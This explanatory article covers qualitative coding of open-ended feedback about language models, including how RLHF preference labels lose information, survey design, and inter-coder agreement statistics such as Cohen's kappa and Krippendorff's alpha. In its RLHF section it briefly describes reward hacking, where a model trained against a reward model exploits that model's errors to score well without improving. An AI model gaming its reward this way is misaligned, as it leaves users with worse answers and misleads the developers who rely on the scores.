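# Qualitative coding of open-ended feedback about language models

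## Free-text feedback, preference labels and qualitative coding

Qualitative coding turns written or spoken answers into data. A researcher reads each answer and attaches short labels describing what it contains, so that the answers can be sorted, compared and counted. Social scientists have long used it on interviews, newspapers and survey comments. More recently they have applied it to what people write about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from very large bodies of existing text. Open-ended feedback here means anything people write or say in their own words about how a model behaves or should behave. The companies that build the models rely mostly on much less detailed feedback, in which a person's preference between two responses is recorded.

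*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces a record from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models and their opinions about them. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied only with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and that it is always good to check the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's reply, and this ranking of one response above the other is a preference label.

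Suppose the same person had also typed, "The first one is years out of date, and I like being told to check, but it could say so in fewer words." Here the person identifies a factual error in the losing reply, approves of the winning reply's reminder to check, and complains about its wordiness. The label records only the ranking. Another person could have chosen the same reply and written, "Right name, but spare me the reminder to check." The two labels would be identical, even though the two people disagree about the reminder.

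### How clicks become training data

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of documents to predict the next word, or fragment of a word. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but not yet much use as an assistant, so they train it further on example answers written by people. These examples are expensive, and no single answer is correct for qualities like tone, politeness or creativity. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one.

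In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people to mark the better one. They use these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. The reward model can then score responses that no person has seen, which makes the method practical on a large scale.

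The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained heavily to maximise its scores can learn to exploit its mistakes, producing responses that score well but are no better.

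Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model, but it still uses preference labels. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judging with a model that compares responses against a short written list of principles. This does bring written language into the training, though the developer, rather than the public, generally chooses the words.

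Turning a person's opinion into a score loses information. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its developers asked annotators to consider whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless, then collapsed these judgements into one reward signal. A comparison between two responses also omits why the annotator chose one and how strongly she preferred it. It does not separate what she likes personally from what she thinks would be good for everyone, and she cannot use it to ask for something that neither response contains. For example, someone who wanted a link to a source about the South African presidency could not have asked for one by clicking, because neither reply included one.

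Developers may recover some of the information lost in a single label when they pool thousands of labels. People who dislike reminders will presumably keep choosing replies without them, and a reward model can learn that pattern.

### Codes, codebooks and valence

An open-ended question avoids some of these limits because it offers no answer options. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of such questions in economics, where they have become common in the last few years. A list of answers draws attention to whatever is on it, while a blank text box lets respondents bring up what is already on their minds, including things the researcher had not thought of. However, writing takes effort, more people skip the question, some answers are vague, and someone has to interpret them all.

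The unit of that work is the code, a short label attached to a piece of text to record one point in it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale use a well-known definition by the methodologist Johnny Saldaña, in which a code assigns a "summative, salient, essence-capturing, and/or evocative attribute" to a portion of data. This broad definition leaves the coder to judge the essence of a passage. A coder might give the invented comment about South Africa the codes *accuracy*, *reminders to verify* and *brevity*.

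Codes usually also need a valence, which indicates whether a response asks for a trait, rejects it or is mixed about it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale record these as 1, −1 and 0. The comment that ends "spare me the reminder to check" should also receive the code *reminders to verify*, but its writer does not want reminders. Without valence, a researcher would count both commenters together as people who mentioned reminders. Recording it lets the researcher report prevalence (the share of responses that receive a given code) separately for people who want reminders and people who do not.

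The codebook lists the codes with their definitions, rules and examples. Haaland and colleagues recommend including negative examples, which are passages that seem to fit a code but do not. For instance, coders may disagree about whether "always cite your sources" counts as a request for *reminders to verify*. Unless the codebook has a rule for such cases, their counts will differ for reasons unrelated to the respondents.

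In inductive coding, researchers read the responses and build the codes from what they find. Haaland and colleagues advise staying close to the respondents' own way of talking. For example, if people say they fear losing a lot of money in the stock market, the code should be "fear of making large losses" rather than "a high degree of risk aversion", which is an economist's description. In deductive coding, researchers fix the codes in advance, often from a theory. This suits hypothesis testing and makes results easier to compare with other work that uses the same codes, but the codes may fit the theory better than they fit the responses.

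Many projects combine an existing list of codes with new ones drawn from the responses. To code what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote about how a model should behave, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale started from a list of human values, then added codes for wishes it did not cover, such as wanting a model to seem human. They grouped requests for concise answers under *interpretability* with requests for plain language and openness about sources, so readers cannot tell from their table how many people find chatbots long-winded. Coding can also lose detail in people's opinions, though less than recording a preference with a click does.

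### Counting codes and interpreting meaning

Researchers disagree about what to do with codes, a disagreement that goes back to two separate traditions. One of them, content analysis, counts the codes. Franzosi, in *Content Analysis*, traces the method to the American political scientist Harold Lasswell and his associates, who saw no reason to use it unless the question was quantitative. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Content Analysis*, describes a scheme for psychiatric interviews that Lasswell published in 1938, in which he sorted patients' responses as pro-self, anti-self, pro-other or anti-other and counted how often each occurred.

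The method developed through the study of propaganda. Much of the early methodological work came from the Experimental Division for the Study of War Time Communications, which Lasswell directed during the Second World War. Rantanen, in *Lasswell's Propaganda Concept Goes to Court*, argues that historians have overlooked another influence, a series of US government legal proceedings between 1939 and 1941. Lasswell's group coded each statement for its "direction", meaning whether it referred positively, negatively or neutrally to a standard such as strength or morality, which is very nearly how opinions about chatbots are coded for valence.

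According to Franzosi, the name "content analysis" first appeared in writing in 1940. In 1952 Bernard Berelson published the first general textbook on the technique, which he defined as the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". "Manifest" means on the surface of the text. The early analysts told coders not to code hidden meanings, because these require interpretation and two coders may well interpret the same text differently. They also wanted coding schemes to come from a theory of politics. Franzosi notes that most later content analysts have instead built their schemes inductively, going back and forth between the text and a draft list of categories.

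Thematic analysis looks for patterns of meaning. Braun and Clarke, the psychologists most closely associated with it, say that it appeared as a method in the 1970s, that researchers long used it inconsistently, and that Richard Boyatzis published good guidelines in 1998. It became popular after their 2006 article. A 2025 analysis in *Nature* ranked that article third among the most cited research works of the century, according to *The Disruptor*, a University of Auckland profile of Virginia Braun.

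In *Using thematic analysis in psychology*, Braun and Clarke describe a theme as something that is important about the data in relation to the research question and has some pattern across the dataset. They do not judge a theme's importance by how often it appears. They suggest it would be silly to accept a theme that appears in 50% of the items and reject one that appears in 47%. Their example is Clarke's research on how lesbian and gay parents presented their families on 26 television talk shows. She identified six key themes, which appeared in anywhere from 2 to 22 of the shows.

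The name "thematic analysis" has since spread to work that Braun and Clarke would not do. In *Conceptual and design thinking for thematic analysis*, they separate three schools. Coding-reliability researchers write a codebook, have several people apply it independently and measure how far they agree, which puts them close to content analysis. Codebook researchers also use a structured list, but for practical reasons such as dividing work among a team, and they do not usually measure agreement. Braun and Clarke call their own approach reflexive. The researcher's subjectivity is the main tool of the analysis, one person usually does all the coding, and the codes keep changing as that person's understanding deepens. A fixed codebook would cut that process short. Braun and Clarke also see no use for agreement scores in this approach because, in their view, an interpretation can be thin or rich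 but cannot be accurate.

Braun and Clarke also object to much of what other researchers call a theme. Suppose a study asks women what keeps them from getting help with postnatal depression, and reports "barriers to support" as a theme. Braun and Clarke would call this a topic summary, because a theme needs a shared idea and these answers share only the question that prompted them. In feedback about chatbots, "comments on sources" would be a topic, while "let me decide for myself what is true" could be a theme that connects requests for citations, requests for several viewpoints and complaints about bias.

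Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale count how many people ask for truthfulness, then read the answers more closely to show that people mean different things by the word. Both steps are useful, but they need different kinds of support. A paper that reports percentages should tell readers whether another coder would have arrived at roughly the same figures, even if it describes its method as thematic analysis.

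### Three senses of "what people want"

The word "want" can also cause confusion. A person may want something from a particular reply, such as the current president's name without a lecture. Preference labels and comments written next to a response are about this kind of want. The same person may also have views on how models should behave in general, which the PRISM survey collected with the instruction, "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave." Finally, people have hopes about what AI will do for their lives, such as teaching their children or taking over the dull part of a job, and these may have little to do with how any reply reads. The Global AI Dialogues, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss, are closer to this last sense, with questions about education, public services and culture. Participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but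 the Nigerian participants took that to mean output quality, while the Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

People's stated general preferences do not straightforwardly predict which reply they will choose in a particular case. Someone who asks for short answers in general may choose the longer of two replies about a worrying symptom without contradicting herself. General instructions also often include exceptions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote respondents who rule out abusive language "unless expressly requested" or who never want a model to sound human "unless otherwise asked".

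Studies use "preference" in different senses, which are easy to confuse. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's title refers to what people want from AI, their respondents wrote about how a model should behave, and the training method the paper criticises depends on choices between particular replies. Their argument may still be right, but evidence about general instructions is not enough on its own to show that the labels fail.

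The central question about open-ended feedback is whether coded text shows wants that preference labels miss, and whether anyone can trust the coding. A want counts as missed only if it is absent from the labels even when a developer pools many thousands of them. A second careful reader must also be able to find it in the text, and the text must reflect what the person wants reasonably well. Haaland and colleagues warn that people's explanations of their own decisions are often after-the-fact rationalisations, although they also cite research in which people describe important parts of their reasoning accurately. The warning applies most directly to comments that explain a choice already made. A general instruction doesn't justify an earlier choice, but it may be only the first thing that came to mind.

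## From a survey question to a finished set of codes

The question partly determines what comes to respondents' minds first, so its wording is the first choice that affects the results. *Writing Survey Questions* (2021), a guide from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, gives an example from January 2003. When pollsters asked people whether they favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, 68% said yes, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

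A question about chatbots can steer people in the same way. The PRISM question suggested professional assistance and storytelling as contexts where a model might behave differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that many respondents then distinguished between the two. Nobody can tell how many would have done so without the hint. Questions that ask about two things at once cause a different problem. If a survey asks how a model should handle facts and feelings, and someone writes only about facts, a coder cannot tell whether the respondent had no view on feelings or just answered the first half. Researchers try to catch these problems beforehand with focus groups, small trial surveys and interviews about how people understood the question.

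Researchers have to persuade people to write. Haaland and colleagues recommend asking open questions early in a survey, asking few of them, and telling respondents roughly how much to write. Telling respondents that the question is very important to the research makes answers longer, while answering on a phone tends to make them shorter. Respondents may also get a chatbot to write the answer, which is a problem in a survey about chatbots. Some researchers block pasting into the text box, though this does not stop bots that fill in the survey themselves.

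### Open and closed questions

Giving people a list of answers would spare researchers most of the coding, but it can change which answers people give. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When the question offered five issues and let people volunteer another, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% when there was no list. Of those who heard the list, 8% gave an answer that was not on it, compared with 43% of those who answered freely.

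The list may have reminded some voters of what had mattered most to them, and it may have led others to pick the economy when they would otherwise have named something more specific. The poll cannot separate these two groups, so neither 58% nor 35% is simply the correct figure. Survey researchers call the second behaviour satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) says that open questions remove the satisficing caused by listed options, but that the extra effort of writing can also cause it.

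People who skip an open question may also differ from those who answer it. Haaland and colleagues cite research in which older, unemployed and retired respondents were more likely to answer open questions. They describe the choice between a list of options and a text box as a trade-off between bias and noise. A list pushes everyone towards the same options. With a text box, one person may write a full paragraph and another only three words, even if they hold the same opinion.

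More detailed answers do not necessarily make better predictions. Baburajan, de Abreu e Silva and Pereira (2022), in *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys*, gave respondents open or closed versions of a questionnaire about attitudes and used the answers to predict behaviour. They converted the open answers to data with topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The models based on closed answers performed better. Topic modelling discards much of what a human coder would notice, so the result may be due more to that technique than to the open questions. Still, it is a reason not to assume that text measures attitudes better because it is more detailed.

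Many surveys use both open-ended and closed questions. Researchers often run a small open-ended study first and turn the most common answers into a list for the main survey. The PRISM survey, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), asked people to write an instruction and also to rate how important various traits of a language model were. When a survey uses both formats, the open question should come first, so that the list cannot influence the answers. Respondents can also do the coding themselves. Haaland and colleagues describe a study of investment choices in which people explained their reasoning in writing and then sorted their explanations into categories taken from earlier pilot studies.

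### What a missing mention means

The PRISM instructions average 40 words, enough for perhaps three or four wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind" preferences, influenced by what respondents had recently seen in the media and by how well they knew AI. A coder leaves the privacy code blank whether a respondent doesn't care about privacy, takes it for granted, didn't think of it, or ran out of patience before getting to it.

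A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Assume that everyone who asks for a trait really wants it. The share of responses that ask for it is then

share who ask = share who want it × share of those people who bring it up.

If 20% of responses ask for privacy, 20% of respondents may want it and all say so, or 80% may want it and only a quarter of them say so. The prevalence of a code is therefore only a minimum for the share of respondents who want the trait.

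The ranking of traits can mislead for the same reason. If 80% of people want a trait but only a quarter of them mention it, it will appear in 20% of responses. A trait that only 30% want but all of them mention would rank higher. Comparisons between groups can also mislead, because people who write longer answers tend to mention more traits. A closed question about the same traits helps, although people may well call anything important once they see it on a list.

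### Why chat users give little feedback

Surveys ask people for their views, but in everyday use people rarely comment on a model's replies. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which just under 4% contained feedback. Much of that feedback was vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

To find out why, they interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research, and five mainly used them for simpler things such as general questions and clothing recommendations. The researchers analysed the interviews with the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a cooperative conversation stay relevant, say what they have evidence for, speak clearly and give the right amount of information. They found four barriers to good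 feedback, each involving failures by both the model and the user:

- *Common ground.* The model drifts away from the goal, and the user restarts the chat or does the work herself.
- *Verifiability.* The model makes things up, and the user skims its output because checking everything takes too long.
- *Communication.* The model does not ask what an unclear request means, and the user cannot find the words to explain it.
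- *Informativeness.* The model does too much or too little, and the user gives it little more than another "try again".

One participant said of the communication barrier, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives". This is a problem for any method that relies on people's own words, though this person might still have been able to pick the better of two replies. Some of the less experienced users did not know that they could give feedback, so developers cannot treat silence in a chat log as satisfaction.

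Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface to lower these barriers. Users could highlight part of a reply and attach a comment, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel of clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, one with FeedbackGPT and one with ordinary ChatGPT, with the order of the systems randomized. The tasks, such as a fellowship application, drew on personal experience, so they required information that only the user had. The researchers coded every message that evaluated, corrected or guided the model's work.

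On average, 32% of a participant's feedback messages referred to the goal of the task with ChatGPT, compared with 58% with FeedbackGPT. The share specific enough to act on rose from 66% to 91%, and the average message grew from 242 characters to 585. The coders judged 78% of messages clear with ChatGPT and 85% with FeedbackGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 20 people. Participants felt FeedbackGPT helped them express themselves, but they still wrote things like "Need one more version". They rated their own productivity almost the same with both systems, and nine of them felt the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

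The tool produces some of this improvement almost automatically. Attaching a comment to a highlighted sentence shows which sentence to change, and FeedbackGPT added the highlighted text to the message, which may account for part of the extra length. The highlighted text probably also showed coders which system a message came from, whereas Haaland and colleagues advise keeping coders unaware of the experimental condition. The participants were volunteers recruited mainly through technology companies and universities. The study gives good evidence that an interface can get people to write longer and more specific feedback, but weaker evidence that it helps them work out what they want to say.

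### Choosing the unit and writing the rules

Once the responses are in, researchers decide how much text each code will apply to. They coded individual messages in the FeedbackGPT experiment and individual sentences in the earlier interviews. In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote*, Zafar and Yousaf (2026) asked 43 undergraduates learning English four open questions about a language model's comments on their essays and their revisions. They treated each student's four answers as one unit and counted a code as present if it applied anywhere in them.

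The figures depend on whether we count users or messages. Suppose one user complains about long-windedness in three of her ten messages and another complains in neither of his two. Half of the users complained, but only a quarter of the messages contain a complaint. Counting messages also gives more weight to people who send more of them. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by calculating a percentage for each participant before averaging.

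Next, someone reads a sample of the responses and writes provisional labels next to them, a step called open coding. The sample's size affects which codes the team will find. Zafar and Yousaf developed their codes from the answers of 10 students, using ChatGPT to suggest and organise codes that they then revised. In the final results, four of the 43 students said that the system had misinterpreted their writing process. A random sample of 10 would have had about a one in three chance of including none of those four. Haaland and colleagues suggest that two researchers read the responses independently before they agree on a list of codes. A second reader can catch opinions that the first overlooks, but only if they appear in the sample.

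The team then merges similar labels and writes the codebook. It has to decide whether a response can receive several codes or only one main code. With one main code, the percentages add up to 100 and everybody counts equally, but the coder must guess which wish mattered most to the writer. Allowing several codes avoids this guess but gives people who write more a greater influence on the totals.

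The codebook should also say how far coders may infer beyond what a respondent wrote. Haaland and colleagues reproduce an entry from a study of social media for the code "fear of missing out". It covers people who mention that fear and people who justify using a platform by saying that others use it. The answer "all my friends are on it" would therefore receive the code without mentioning fear. That inference may be sensible, but a reader who sees only the code's name will not know that the researchers made it.

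### One response, two codings

An invented response to a question about how a chatbot should behave reads, "Give me facts with sources and no human-like chatter, unless I ask for a story." Two coders use the same short codebook, which allows several codes per response. They record valence as 1, 0 or −1 and use a dash when a code does not apply.

| Code | Definition | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
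| Accuracy | Statements should be correct | – | 1 |
| Sources | The model should say where information comes from | 1 | 1 |
| Human-likeness | The model should talk like a person | −1 | 0 |
| Storytelling | The model should be good at fiction | – | 1 |

Coder A codes only what the respondent explicitly asks for. She reads "facts with sources" as a single request about sources, and "no human-like chatter" as a rejection of human-likeness. Stories come up only in the exception, so she leaves storytelling blank. Coder B makes some inferences. He assumes that someone who wants sourced facts wants them to be correct, and that someone who expects to ask for stories wants good ones. He marks human-likeness as mixed because the respondent rejects it in one situation and seems to accept it in another.

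Both codings are defensible, but the coders agree on only one of four codes. If one respondent in ten wrote something similar, and the coders agreed about everyone else, their figures for accuracy would differ by ten percentage points. Leaving out valence would raise their agreement, because both would then mark human-likeness as present, but it would hide the rejection.

Neither coding would show a developer that this person accepts a human voice in fiction. Coder A's −1 groups her with someone who wrote "never pretend to be human", and Coder B's 0 groups her with someone who wrote "a little warmth is fine, but don't overdo it". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss such caveats in the PRISM answers under their customisation code, which can show that a response contains a condition but not which trait it applies to.

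The remedy is a separate field where the coder copies the condition next to the code it qualifies, here "unless I ask for a story" next to human-likeness. The field needs its own rules. The exception might also cover sources, since few people want citations in a story, but the wording is ambiguous. "Unless" also only removes the objection to human-like talk, so the person may tolerate it in stories without wanting it. Before counting the conditions, someone must also decide whether "unless I ask" and "except in creative work" belong in the same category.

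Even with this field, the codes leave out how strongly she feels and which request matters most to her. Researchers who keep the original responses can still recode them to capture what they missed, but they can't do this with feedback that consists only of a click.

### Piloting and settling disagreements

A pilot reveals such problems before they affect the whole dataset. Haaland and colleagues recommend that coders train together, then code the same batch independently and compare results. The team merges codes that nobody can tell apart and tightens unclear definitions. After a pilot on the invented response, it might add the rule "a request for sources does not count as a request for accuracy". The rule would make the coders consistent, but it could not settle what this person meant. Coders should also not know the research hypothesis, since someone who expects people to dislike human-like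 chatbots may be quicker to assign a −1.

Two people then independently code some or all of the responses. In Zafar and Yousaf's study, two research assistants coded all 43 students' responses. Sharma and colleagues had a second coder check a random 20% of the feedback messages, and the first author coded the rest alone. Double coding only a sample is common because it takes less work. It shows how consistently two people apply the codebook, but most of the published figures then rest on one person's reading.

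Coders can settle disagreements by discussing them or by giving them to a third person. Discussion may expose a misreading, but it may also favour whoever is more senior or more stubborn. If the same code keeps causing disputes, its definition probably needs work. In Zafar and Yousaf's study, ChatGPT recommended a decision for each dispute based on the codebook, and one of the two researchers then reread the original response and decided.

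These decisions matter most for rare codes. The two assistants disagreed on 29 of 602 decisions, and four of those concerned the code for requests for a faster system or a better interface. The published agreement figures imply that both assistants agreed on that code for two students. The final count was five, but it could have been from two to six students, or 5% to 14% of the group, depending on how the four disputes were resolved.

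### Coding the rest and grouping codes into themes

Once the codebook works, the team freezes it and codes the remaining responses. If a coder changes a definition halfway through, the earlier and later responses follow different rules, and someone must recode the earlier ones. The team also has to decide what to do with answers like "N/A" or "I don't know". Leaving them out raises every percentage, because the same number of mentions is divided by fewer people. Zafar and Yousaf kept all 43 students in their totals, including those who gave such answers to individual questions.

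The percentages are hard to interpret without the questions that produced them. In the same study, 34 students were coded as saying that the system had recognised why they revised their essays, and 20 as saying that it had noticed activity such as pauses and deletions. One of the four questions was directly about whether the system had understood their reasons for revising, but none addressed pauses and deletions as directly, so the gap may partly reflect what the students were asked.

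The last step is to group codes into themes. Zafar and Yousaf grouped three of their codes under the idea that a system can detect a revision without understanding why the student made it. Nine students said the feedback matched their writing process only partly, four said it had misinterpreted the process, and five said it had treated small corrections, such as spelling, as deeper changes. Because these codes share an idea, the group is closer to what Braun and Clarke mean by a theme than a heading like "comments on revision" would be.

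The three counts add up to 18, but a student could receive more than one of the codes, so anywhere from nine to 18 students could have expressed the theme. To find the exact number, researchers have to go back to the coded responses and count each student once.

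## Measuring agreement between coders

Zafar and Yousaf's two research assistants agreed on 95.2% of their 602 decisions, disagreeing on only 29. But in the final coding, 430 of the 602 decisions were that a code did not apply to a student. Two people who decide that most codes don't apply will agree on many decisions, even if they interpret the codes quite differently.

Two coders can agree without reading the items. In an extreme example from Third Bit's online lesson *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, both label every item "bug fix" and agree 100% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer measures that correct for the agreement expected by chance. They use the same measures when one of the coders is a language model.

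### Cohen's kappa

The most common of these measures is Cohen's kappa, written κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of responses on which the two coders would match, on average, if each kept the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them to responses at random. The top of the fraction is the coders' actual agreement minus chance agreement, and the bottom is perfect agreement minus chance agreement. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, agreement at chance level gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. In the "bug fix" example, chance agreement is 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero and kappa has no value.

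Suppose coders A and B read the same 150 responses about how a chatbot should behave and decide whether each one asks for privacy. Few of the responses do.

| Privacy (rare) | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Coder A: no | 7 | 125 | 132 |
| Total | 17 | 133 | 150 |

The coders agree on 135 of the 150 responses, or 90%. Coder A said yes to 12.0% of them and Coder B to 11.3%. If they had scattered their answers at random, both would have said yes to 0.120 × 0.113 of the responses, about 1.4%, and both would have said no to 0.880 × 0.887 of them, about 78.0%. Chance agreement is the sum, 79.4%, so

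κ = (0.900 − 0.794) / (1 − 0.794) ≈ 0.51.

Now suppose they code the same responses for accuracy, which about half of the respondents ask for.

| Accuracy (common) | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 67 | 8 | 75 |
| Coder A: no | 7 | 68 | 75 |
| Total | 74 | 76 | 150 |

There are again 15 disagreements, so raw agreement is still 90%. But chance agreement is only 50%, and

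κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

For privacy, chance alone would produce about 119 matches. The coders could exceed that by at most 31, and they exceeded it by 16. For accuracy, chance would produce 75 matches, and the coders exceeded that by 60 out of a possible 75.

Because of the prevalence effect, the same number of disagreements gives a lower kappa for a rare code than for one that applies to about half of the responses. Kappa is also lower for a code that applies to nearly every response, because the coders could agree simply by applying it every time.

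The low score is justified in this example, even with 90% agreement. At least one coder marked 25 responses as asking for privacy, but both coders marked only 10 of those, or 40%. For accuracy, they both marked 67 out of 82, or 82%. A developer who asked each coder for all the privacy requests would get two rather different sets of responses. Some people find it paradoxical that such high agreement can produce such a low score, and Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability* covers this as "the kappa paradox". The score does not measure how careful the coders are, since two equally careful people will tend to score lower on a rare code than on a common one.

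The effect appears in Zafar and Yousaf's data. Their assistants agreed on 39 of the 43 students (90.7%) for each of three codes. Kappa was 0.81 for comments that the system had noticed writing activity such as pauses, 0.76 for comments that it had understood the reasons for revisions, and 0.45 for requests for a faster system or a better interface. In the final coding, these codes applied to 20, 34 and five students, respectively. Zafar and Yousaf suggest reading the 0.45 alongside the high raw agreement. That agreement offers little reassurance, because 37 of the 39 agreements were that the student had made no such request.

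### How much a sample of 150 can settle

Coders usually double-code only part of a dataset, so kappa is an estimate. A rough 95% interval is

κ ± 1.96 × √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement, pₑ is the chance agreement and n is the number of double-coded responses. For privacy this gives 0.51 ± 0.23, or about 0.28 to 0.75. At the lower end the coders barely share an understanding of the code, while at the upper end most researchers would be satisfied. For accuracy the interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.90.

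Double-coding 150 responses, a tenth of a dataset the size of the 1,500 PRISM instructions, is already a good deal of work. But the team would have to double-code roughly 800 to estimate kappa for the privacy code to within 0.1. Rare codes need large random samples because few of the responses involve them.

When a code is rare, a team can double-code extra responses that seem likely to contain it. This is useful because it gives the coders more hard cases to disagree about. However, it also makes the code more common in the sample than in the full dataset, which may by itself raise kappa.

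### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance disagreement by pooling all the coders' answers, whereas kappa takes into account how often each coder gives each answer. In the privacy example, observed disagreement is 10% and expected disagreement is about 20.7%, so alpha is 0.52, almost the same as kappa.

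In simple cases, then, the choice of measure makes little difference. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, calculated both kappa and alpha when they sorted conference papers by whether qualitative methods were the main method, a secondary method or absent. Two of them disagreed about seven papers out of 70, so raw agreement was again 90%. Kappa was 0.849 and alpha was 0.85. These scores are higher than the score for accuracy because there were three categories and chance agreement was only about a third.

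Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when there are more than two coders or when some codes are missing. For example, five people might share a large dataset so that two of them code each response, but not always the same two. Cohen's kappa cannot handle this directly because it compares one fixed pair of coders, while alpha can use every response that at least two people coded.

Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, which matters for valence. If one coder records −1 for human-likeness and the other records 1, they have read the response in opposite ways, whereas coders who record −1 and 0 disagree much less. Treating the values as plain categories would count both disagreements equally. Alpha for ordered values and weighted kappa both give more weight to the larger disagreement.

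A blank means that a code does not apply, so it has no position on this scale. One solution is to measure agreement in two steps, first on whether the code applies and then on its valence in the responses where both coders applied it. In the privacy example, the second step would use only 10 responses.

### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. On the best-known scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, values up to 0.20 mean slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to McDonald and colleagues, the scale had about 46,000 citations by 2019, although Landis and Koch described their divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

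Other scales use the same words for different values. UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025) labels 0.41 to 0.60 as fair and 0.61 to 0.80 as moderate. The privacy code, at 0.51, has moderate agreement on the 1977 scale but fair agreement on the library's. The code's interval runs from fair to substantial on the 1977 scale, so neither label is very informative.

Krippendorff gives a stricter rule for alpha. He writes that it is customary to require at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit even for tentative conclusions. This rule is also a convention, and no calculation shows that a finding becomes trustworthy at 0.667. The agreement a team needs depends on how it will use the codes. Coders can disagree often and still give a rough idea of which complaints are common, but that much disagreement may undermine a claim that one group makes a rare request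 twice as often as another.

Researchers can also use verbal labels to make almost any score sound acceptable. McDonald and colleagues found 11 papers that described their agreement in words such as "sufficient", "satisfactory" or "fair to good". One team said its kappa of 0.54 reflected a codebook that was meaningful "but not too restrictive". To limit such after-the-fact reasoning, McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers choose a target before coding, justify it and perhaps register it publicly.

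### One score for many codes

A codebook may contain dozens of codes, and papers often report a single score for all of them, which can hide differences between codes. The kappas in the two examples above, 0.51 and 0.80, average 0.66, a value that describes neither privacy nor accuracy. A team could instead put all 300 decisions into one table and calculate kappa once. Raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.76.

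The pooled figure is higher because it counts knowing which code is common as agreement beyond chance. Both coders said yes to accuracy far more often than to privacy, so their answers match more often than they would if each coder's yeses were spread at random across both codes. That is little evidence that they can pick out the responses that ask for privacy. A reader who sees "κ = 0.76" cannot tell that agreement on one of the two codes is low.

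Zafar and Yousaf avoid this by publishing a kappa for each of their 14 codes. The median is 0.77, and five codes fall below 0.66. Even a single code's kappa can be misleading when the code is very rare. The code for requests for clearer grading criteria had a perfect kappa of 1, but only one student made such a request. If one of the assistants had missed it, they would still have agreed about 42 of the 43 students, but kappa would have been 0.

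### Agreement before and after discussion

If coders A and B discussed their 15 disagreements about privacy and settled all of them, they would have the same code for every response, and kappa would be 1. Because that agreement would come from the discussion, it would not be evidence that anyone could apply the codebook without one.

An agreement score is informative only if the coders worked separately on the responses it covers. Virginia Tech advises teams that build their codebook through discussion and also need a score to set aside responses they have not discussed and code those independently first. Zafar and Yousaf were right to calculate their scores from the assistants' two original sets of codes and to use the settled codes only for the final counts.

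Discussion can still improve the coding, and McDonald and colleagues say that a team may learn more from finding where it disagrees than from showing that it agrees. But people also agree for bad reasons. Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, discusses power differences, groupthink and a tit-for-tat pattern in which coders make strategic compromises, none of which would be visible in the settled codes.

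It also matters who the coders are. Two people who spent weeks writing a codebook together share an understanding that they may not have written down. They can agree closely when coding new responses separately, even if someone else would misapply the codebook. Zafar and Yousaf wrote their codebook and two research assistants applied it, which is a better test of the written definitions.

### Two studies from 2026

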